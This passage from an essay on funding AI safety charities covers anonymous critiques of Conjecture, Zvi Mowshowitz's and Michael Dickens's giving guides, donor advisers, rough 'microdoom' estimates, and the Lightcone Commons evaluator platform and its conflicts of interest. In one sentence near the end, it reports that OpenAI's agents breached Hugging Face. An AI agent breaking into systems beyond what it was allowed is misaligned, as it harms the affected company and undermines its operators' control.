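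Conjecture agreed that its research had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly, but called the critique a "hit piece". A commenter argued that Conjecture was trying many ideas quickly in search of a rare big success, so its early results were a poor guide. Omega answered that $10 million pays for about 33 years of one person's work at a generous $300,000 a year, which should produce either a success or some informative failures. That is a reasonable test for an organisation of this size, but Omega applied it too early, when Conjecture was about 18 months old and, by Omega's own estimate, a third of the team worked on commercial products.

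Omega's most serious charge was that Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, told investors mainly about products but told safety funders about safety. Omega would not identify its sources, and Conjecture complained that it could not answer accusations whose details were hidden. The commenter, who also could not share everything, had heard from people who had worked at Conjecture that investors knew about its safety aims. Omega then clarified that investors had heard about safety but had come away thinking products were the main focus. Because both Omega and the commenter relied on unnamed sources, readers could not tell whose account was right.

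Conjecture also accused Omega of using confidential discussions it had held in 2022 with advisers to the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omega replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and its own impressions. It removed two passages that might have drawn on those discussions.

The same commenter thought that telling people not to join an organisation required extremely strong evidence. Another replied that nobody asks for much evidence when someone publicly recommends an employer, and saw no reason to ask for more when someone warns against one. The first commenter mostly agreed, though he still wanted milder wording, and Omega made its recommendation more precise. I think most donors would agree that the second commenter was right, because a field will look better than it is if criticism requires more evidence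 than praise.

### What anonymity gained and cost

Anonymity probably made the critiques possible, and it also helped one of the critics to write. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception* (2023) and related comments, Omega's non-technical author described feeling less attached to the criticisms and less worried about status. But the work took many weekends and earned no public credit, and the author thought readers might have been kinder to a named critic. It was also hard to find technical experts willing to do unpaid, anonymous work that would attract hostility.

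Readers could not check who was making the accusations, and Omega told them not to assume that it had nothing to gain. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* (2023) called this an obvious opening for abuse and suggested that a small panel of trusted people check anonymous critics' credentials and conflicts of interest. Such a panel could have told readers whether Omega worked for a rival, but it would also have had to interview Omega's sources to settle the charges against Leahy. The proposal was also posted from a throwaway account, and one reader remarked that if people were afraid to criticise even Omega openly, Omega's own fear was probably justified.

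Manifund, a funding platform, asked for Omega's opinion of Apollo Research, a new group that had applied to the platform for money. Omega had promised critiques of Anthropic and Constellation, and a reader later regretted that the series had not continued.

### How a recommender works

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog mostly about AI, publishes his assessments under his own name. Much of his information comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. SFF invites recommenders to study applications and propose how to divide a funder's money. Mowshowitz was a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025. He says Tallinn set up SFF largely so that other people would make the grant decisions and Tallinn could talk to people without wondering whether they wanted a grant.

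A round works roughly like this:

1. Recommenders read the applications and investigate as many as they can.
2. For each charity, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve falls as the charity covers its most important needs.
3. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, depending on how far they trust each one's judgement.
4. Software uses the curves to simulate how the money would be divided. Recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the funders then settle the grants.

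The curves make recommenders consider the value of an additional dollar, which Larks' comparison of output with budget did not. The curves are still opinions, often formed in a hurry. Mowshowitz spent far more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application.

### The Big Nonprofits Posts

In 2021 Mowshowitz struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2024 there were more than twice as many, and they were better. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) shared what he had learned with donors who wanted to reduce AI risk but did not know where to give. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) combined his findings from both rounds, added some organisations that had not applied, and used a stricter standard for inclusion.

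Each entry gives the organisation's focus, its leader and two labels. The first label is Mowshowitz's confidence, high, medium or low, that the organisation is a good choice. Even "low" is praise, because he leaves out most organisations. The second label is how much money the organisation could use, where "low" means less than about $250,000, "medium" means up to about $2 million, and "high" means more than that.

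Mowshowitz rated his confidence in a group separately from its need for money, as his entries for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, show. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and risked what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to speak about the company. In 2024 Mowshowitz rated his confidence in the group as high and its need for money as medium. He had played its war game about the arrival of advanced AI, and he thought Kokotajlo deserved a reward for what he had already done. A year later Mowshowitz's confidence was still high, partly because the US vice president had read the group's scenario *AI 2027*, but he changed its need to "none right now" because private donors and SFF had given it enough.

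Mowshowitz tells readers to use their own theory of what will help, to ignore his where they disagree, and to look for people whose work they know first-hand. Large funders have probably already funded the opportunities that anyone can recognise, so the well-known ones that still need money may be ones they examined and rejected. A donor who knows of good work that funders have not heard of avoids this problem. This is good advice for someone who works in the field, but most donors read such a guide because they lack first-hand knowledge.

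He also warns against giving only where the next dollar is most urgently needed. If donors always wait until an important project is in danger, charities that save money lose out to charities that put their best work at risk. This is a fair objection to Larks' use of reserves, though a donor who ignores need altogether may fund little extra work.

The posts contain hardly any outright criticism. Mowshowitz silently leaves out organisations that he considers a poor use of additional money, and he removes any that ask. A missing organisation may therefore be one he rejected, one he does not know or one that asked to be removed. Some of his praise also rests on evidence that readers cannot see. In 2024 he rated his confidence in the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, as high after seeing private information that persuaded him it had helped improve safety practices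 at a major AI company.

Mowshowitz is open about his conflicts of interest. Both posts begin with his own organisation, Balsa Research, which campaigns against a US shipping law, followed by his blog. He lists his confidence in each as high. His top choice in 2025 was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue. He disclosed that he sat on the board of its former parent organisation, published on LessWrong and had known everyone involved for a long time.

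### Michael Dickens

Michael Dickens, an individual donor, wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) that he had given too little weight to human extinction for emotional reasons and had since changed his mind. He ranked AI above the other threats and stated his confidence in each comparison. For example, he was 95% confident that engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction, and 85% confident that nuclear war is less of an extinction risk than AI. He doubted that researchers would learn to control superintelligent AI before somebody built it, so he preferred policy work, particularly advocacy for governments to slow or pause AI development.

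That led him to five finalists, which *Where I Am Donating in 2024* lists as the AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and MIRI. An Open Philanthropy grant investigator commented that the funder had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, and was glad that Dickens liked it too. Mowshowitz also rated Palisade highly. He and Dickens agreed less about who needed money:

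| Organisation | Could use, according to Mowshowitz (2024) | Dickens' verdict (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | $250,000 to $2 million | Finalist |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | More than $2 million | Would fund if he had more money |
| AI Policy Institute | $250,000 to $2 million | Might fund if he had a lot more money |
| Center for AI Safety | More than $2 million | Good, but not short of money |

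Mowshowitz's figure for the Center for AI Safety also covers its advocacy arm, which may explain part of the last disagreement.

Dickens gave mainly to PauseAI US, which organises protests for a pause in AI development. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) he planned to give it another $40,000. He had since studied research on protests and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help. He was less sure about small protests, because the good evidence concerned nationwide ones. He also valued the group's letter-writing campaigns to Congress, which he believed nobody else was running, and noted that the group had no support from grantmakers.

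He was frank about the weakest step in his argument. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, expected no plan to work, and considered a pause the least bad option, adding, "I don't have a strong argument for why I believe this." The lack of grantmaker support probably makes his money matter more to PauseAI US, but it may also mean that grantmakers looked at the group and decided against it. They are unlikely to have overlooked it, because PauseAI US described itself in the comments on *A Case for Donating to AI Risk Reduction* as the leading AI risk candidate in the EA Forum's donation election.

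Dickens wrote that he was not qualified to evaluate policy organisations but did not trust anyone else enough to do it for him. He trusted SFF most among the grantmakers. He gave MIRI a "stable preference bonus" because he had also liked it in 2015, which he took as a sign that he would continue to like it. But MIRI was mainly a research group in 2015, and by 2025 it was promoting a book and campaigning for a global ban on superintelligence. His lasting approval is therefore better evidence of his trust in MIRI's people than of the value of any one programme.

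He also considered funding work to keep AI from being bad for animals. He reasoned that if there is a 20% chance that an AI which serves humans well would be bad for animals, and work on that problem gets far less than 20% of the funding AI safety gets, then an extra dollar may do more good there. This assumes that the two problems are about equally easy to make progress on. He stayed with AI risk because the advocacy he favoured was also short of money, and because a pause would give people more time to work on both problems.

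One commenter on the 2025 post complained that most people in the effective altruism community who expect human-level AI soon have not engaged with the best technical counterarguments. Another worried that people with large investments in AI stocks could not be impartial about a pause. Neither addressed the choice of PauseAI US over other charities. A third reader had given almost $30,000 in the past year, 70% of it to AI policy organisations, and said Dickens' posts had inspired much of this giving. Most of the policy money went to Palisade, so the reader had evidently used the posts to find candidates rather than simply copying Dickens' first choice.

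Donors can also hear directly from the charities. PauseAI US asked for money and votes in a comment on *A Case for Donating to AI Risk Reduction*. Another commenter there recommended the Nonlinear Network, where donors can browse many AI safety projects that need money and see what experts think of their applications. Such a listing could help donors find small groups that Mowshowitz and Dickens had never examined.

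## Advisers, pooled funds and paid evaluators, 2022 to 2026

Mowshowitz and Dickens explained their choices but left the decision to readers. Donors who would rather not choose can give to a pooled fund, whose managers decide for them, or follow a donor adviser, an organisation that researches giving opportunities for donors. Either way, they have to judge the people who pick the charities, which requires knowing how those people think.

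The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), to which Larks donated in 2021, began explaining its grants to donors in less detail as it made more of them. *December 2021* (2021), its report on one round of grants, had shorter explanations than usual because the managers were short of time. The fund promised one-sentence summaries of most future grants, with more on the large or interesting ones. It also predicted that small donations would no longer be enough and that it would rely mainly on larger funders.

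That prediction no longer held by 2023, when the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, reported that it had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard because it was unsure how much money it would have. Bergal expected the standard to depend more on individual donations than before. The fund had cut back its explanations shortly before it again needed donations from the public, although Bergal's report did include written reasons for grants. Sempere's retrospective on the fund's grants is the kind of evidence that would let donors trust the managers without reading every write-up, but it covered only 2018 and 2019.

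Founders Pledge, a donor adviser, tried to keep more of GiveWell's approach. In 2023 one of its staff described its method for longtermist charities as somewhere between rules of thumb, such as an organisation's track record, and GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, depending on what was possible in each field. It had done much of this work on climate change and nuclear risk, where people at least tend to agree on whether a project helps or harms. Most of the work was at an early stage, and the numerical part was not ready to publish.

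Founders Pledge recommended the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and published its reasons. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, listed the programme as a top charity because Founders Pledge had recommended it. A donor who used that list was trusting Giving What We Can to pick a good adviser and the adviser to pick a good charity. This saves everyone work, but any error in the adviser's recommendation also affects the donor's choice.

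### Why the field had no GiveWell

These details about Founders Pledge come from a 2023 EA Forum discussion, *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects*. The donor who started it complained that existing funds made grants and in effect said "just trust us", and gave this as one reason for not having moved any donations to longtermist causes. The replies offered several explanations, some of which have held up better than others.

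Many people pointed to the small number of funders. GiveWell serves many small donors, whereas a few large funders paid for nearly all longtermist work and had their own staff assess it. One respondent guessed that at least the best fifth of longtermist organisations would be funded anyway, so a public ranking would change little.

This is much less true in 2026. After that year's SFF round, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more money than the round had. He also expected a lot of new money from people who could sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public on 19 November, the date of Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, had predicted that wealth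 from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies listed. His projection covers all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. But even 1% would be $400 million a year, and many of the donors will have no grantmaking staff.

A better explanation, which still holds, was that people disagreed about what helps. One respondent thought that opinions about particular projects, especially in AI, were "very intuition-based and kind of arbitrary". An evaluator with a single ranking would have to take a side, and donors might then rely too heavily on its worldview. The evaluator might also favour whatever is easiest to measure, such as climate work over AI safety. Somebody suggested rating only things like research quality and workplace culture, leaving donors to decide which problem mattered most. Another reader doubted that many subfields agree on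 what good research is. Omega's critiques, published the same year, support that doubt, since much of the argument over Redwood was about the quality of its papers.

Expertise was scarce too. Capable people preferred to work at Open Philanthropy or in the field itself. Larks, who had evaluated charities for years, said the work had become painful and that he rarely learned whether it helped anyone. Some respondents blamed a lack of money, because large funders had shown little interest in paying for evaluation, but money was not the whole problem. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund offered in the same discussion to pay Larks for new editions, and none appeared.

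The shortage has since got worse. SFF asks each recommender for about 30 hours, and in 2026 more than 200 applications remained after a first filter. That allows about nine minutes per application if no time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz, who had evaluated many of the applicants before and again worked more than the required hours, thought the process was breaking down.

### Counting microdooms

The longest argument in 2023 was about feedback. As Karnofsky had found with SI, a charity that aims to prevent a catastrophe has no results to count. A guest manager at the LTFF thought rough numbers would still be better than nothing and offered two estimates in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe:

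- **A campaign for a law on training the most advanced AI models.** The manager gave it a 4% chance of success and assumed the law would cut the risk by one percentage point. Multiplying the two gives 400 microdooms.
- **A year of research by an average participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.** Suppose that researchers had so far put in 3,000 person-years and solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs to survive. One more year is then worth about 1.6 microdooms.

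Taken literally, the two estimates make the campaign worth about 250 years of research. The manager called both estimates terrible and noted that a bad law might do harm. If its effect were minus five points instead of plus one, the estimate for the campaign would be minus 2,000 microdooms. The manager believed that ten hours of work on each estimate would reduce the uncertainty considerably.

A critic replied that it was unclear what "half of what humanity needs" meant, and that a final figure would mislead donors who did not know the field. The critic preferred that charities publish their own estimates so that informed readers could inspect the assumptions. Sempere's work on ALLFED suggests the critic was right about the final figure, since his inputs changed the result from near certainty to about even odds. It also shows that such estimates can be useful, because he could identify which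 guesses changed the result.

A biosecurity researcher objected that one can test a project's earlier steps. A team that wants to spot pandemics sooner can check how well it finds known viruses in sequencing data. The critic accepted this but noted that inferring a lower risk of extinction from such a test requires several more guesses, such as whether the next catastrophic disease will be a known one.

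Evaluators of AI safety work have more of these early steps to look at now than they had in 2023. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate, according to Stan. An evaluator can count that in Redwood's favour, because a leading company wanted its skills. It is still hard to say how far the investigation reduced the risk of catastrophe. Faster progress also makes evaluation harder. Another respondent had argued in 2023 that evaluators do best in fields that change slowly, where a review stays valid for years.

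### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, had already tried paying evaluators a flat fee through Lightspeed Grants, which gave five of them $20,000 each. Running the round took perhaps eight months of staff time. In *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again*, someone replying on behalf of the programme explained that the work had not paid well and that being sued by the bankrupt exchange FTX had added to the difficulty.

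In 2026 Lightcone tried a percentage instead. Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's chief executive, announced a platform in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) on which funders can back charities directly or let evaluators they trust decide. The platform adapts the software behind SFF but drops the rule that every evaluator must look at every application. Lightcone plans a new round every three months.

Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, or less if they distribute large amounts. At the 5% rate, $1 million of grants made through evaluators earns the evaluators $20,000 and Lightcone $30,000. An evaluator therefore has to attract $1 million to earn the $20,000 that Lightspeed paid as a flat fee.

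Each participant writes a funding order, a list showing where the first dollar should go, where the next should go once the first charity has enough, and so on. Funders can list evaluators as well as charities. When two funders want to support the same charity or evaluator, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving in that round.

Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to have $200,000. The larger funder pays $150,000 and the smaller pays $50,000. If the larger funder instead thinks the project should get only $100,000, while the smaller thinks it should get $150,000, they split the first $100,000 three to one and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. The rule removes much of the temptation to wait and see whether somebody else will pay. Larks had complained about that temptation when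 Open Philanthropy limited its grants to half of a charity's needs.

Before the first round, Habryka expected funders to give between $15 million and $25 million, and his tentative list added up to about $24 million. It included $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. The LTFF and a related fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, were to add about $2 million each. The platform was built with newly rich donors in mind, but roughly three-fifths of the money on the list was to come from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who had funded AI safety for years. Applications closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* now announces that the round-one grants are decided.

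### What the fee rewards

An evaluator on the platform earns more by winning funders' trust, and the easiest way to do that may be to agree with them. Good results would also win trust, but they can take years to appear, while funders choose evaluators every three months. The fee also rewards optimism about the field as a whole, because an evaluator who told funders to hold on to their money, as Karnofsky told SI's donors in 2012, would earn nothing.

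The percentage is the same whichever charities an evaluator picks, so it gives no direct reason to prefer large grants, but the time needed to investigate them might. A $20,000 grant can take as long to investigate as a $2 million one, so someone with several million dollars to place will be tempted to start with the big organisations. Habryka himself believes that many of the most effective grants are small. The platform partly addresses this problem through "direct grantors", who receive a budget from a funder and can spend it immediately on whatever they like. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round refills the grantor's budget.

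The main safeguard is openness among the participants. Funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money, and they can leave if they dislike what they see. By default, all evaluators and funders can see each evaluator's funding order and question it in writing or in recorded debates, but nobody can veto anybody else's grant. This openness should catch an evaluator who is careless or flatters a funder, if funders do the reading. Habryka suggests that funders spend about ten hours if they don't already know an evaluator they trust, and about 50 if they want to choose charities without help.

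The safeguards are weaker against conflicts of interest. The first evaluators included Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the head of the LTFF, and Habryka, whose own charity runs the platform and also depends on donations. The announcement says that evaluators may recommend any organisation, and it makes no exception for their own. Other participants would presumably notice if an evaluator favoured their own employer, but nearly everyone in the field knows everyone else, and one respondent complained in 2023 that such friendliness left too little candid criticism. Pseudonyms, which the platform allows, might help, though Habryka expects pseudonymous evaluators to attract less money because funders cannot look up their other work.

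Lightcone's staff also rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. A reader asked how much those ratings would influence funding, which is a reasonable concern when evaluators are too busy to read everything.

Very little of this helps an ordinary donor. The platform is for people who give at least $100,000 a year, and evaluators write for them and for each other, whereas Larks and Mowshowitz published their opinions free for anyone to read. Mowshowitz, who was an evaluator in the first round, had planned a third edition of his public guide for 2026. His *Giving Tuesday* (2026), posted on 1 December, says he had not had the time and offers a shorter update with his top choices. The update followed a letter seeking $650,000 for Balsa Research, his own organisation. Evaluators have limited time and only the platform work pays by the million, so it may draw them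 away from public guides, though Mowshowitz did not blame the platform and one missed year may mean nothing.

### Donors whose money comes from AI

Mowshowitz thinks most of the new donors will give badly on their own. Because they are busy and know little about philanthropy, he expects them to pick safe, famous charities, hand the money to cautious foundations that all make the same mistakes, or be won over by someone who is good at asking for money. He thinks the sensible ones will also fear that once they start giving, they will never again have a normal conversation with a friend. He has a similar worry about himself, that people may treat an evaluator differently once he influences millions of dollars. This had not happened to him at SFF, but he was watching for it.

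Other critics worry more about where the money comes from. On the day Anthropic listed, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement behind much of this giving had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. A donor with most of their wealth in Anthropic shares would lose a lot of money if PauseAI US achieved its goals, but none if a research group made Anthropic's models a little safer. An evaluator whose income is 2% of such donors' grants therefore has a reason not to argue strongly for groups like PauseAI US.

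Selling the shares removes the financial part of the conflict, though a former employee may still have friends at the company and believe in what it is doing. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the established donors Tallinn and Moskovitz also have large financial stakes in AI. He asked how likely it was that the leading companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that an AI model had estimated 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Such a crash would make the charities' donors poorer and reduce the charities' income, although another comment suggested that the money would matter less after a crash, presumably because dangerous AI would be further off.

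The best reply to Williams is that the evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the best-known advocates of stopping the development of superintelligence. MIRI campaigns for a global ban. No funder on the platform can block their recommendations. Closeness can also be useful, as Open Philanthropy's early warnings to Redwood showed. But the reply is limited, because Yudkowsky and Soares can direct money only if funders choose to follow them, and the donors with the most to lose from a ban can choose other evaluators.

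The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists separate "Fairness" and "Freedom" tracks beside the main one. Each had its own recommenders, which ensured that Tallinn heard from people with different concerns. Habryka decided against special tracks because he considers them too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. Funders may bring their own evaluators, so a donor who distrusts the AI industry can hire a critic of it, but a donor who made a fortune in the industry would have to choose to do so.
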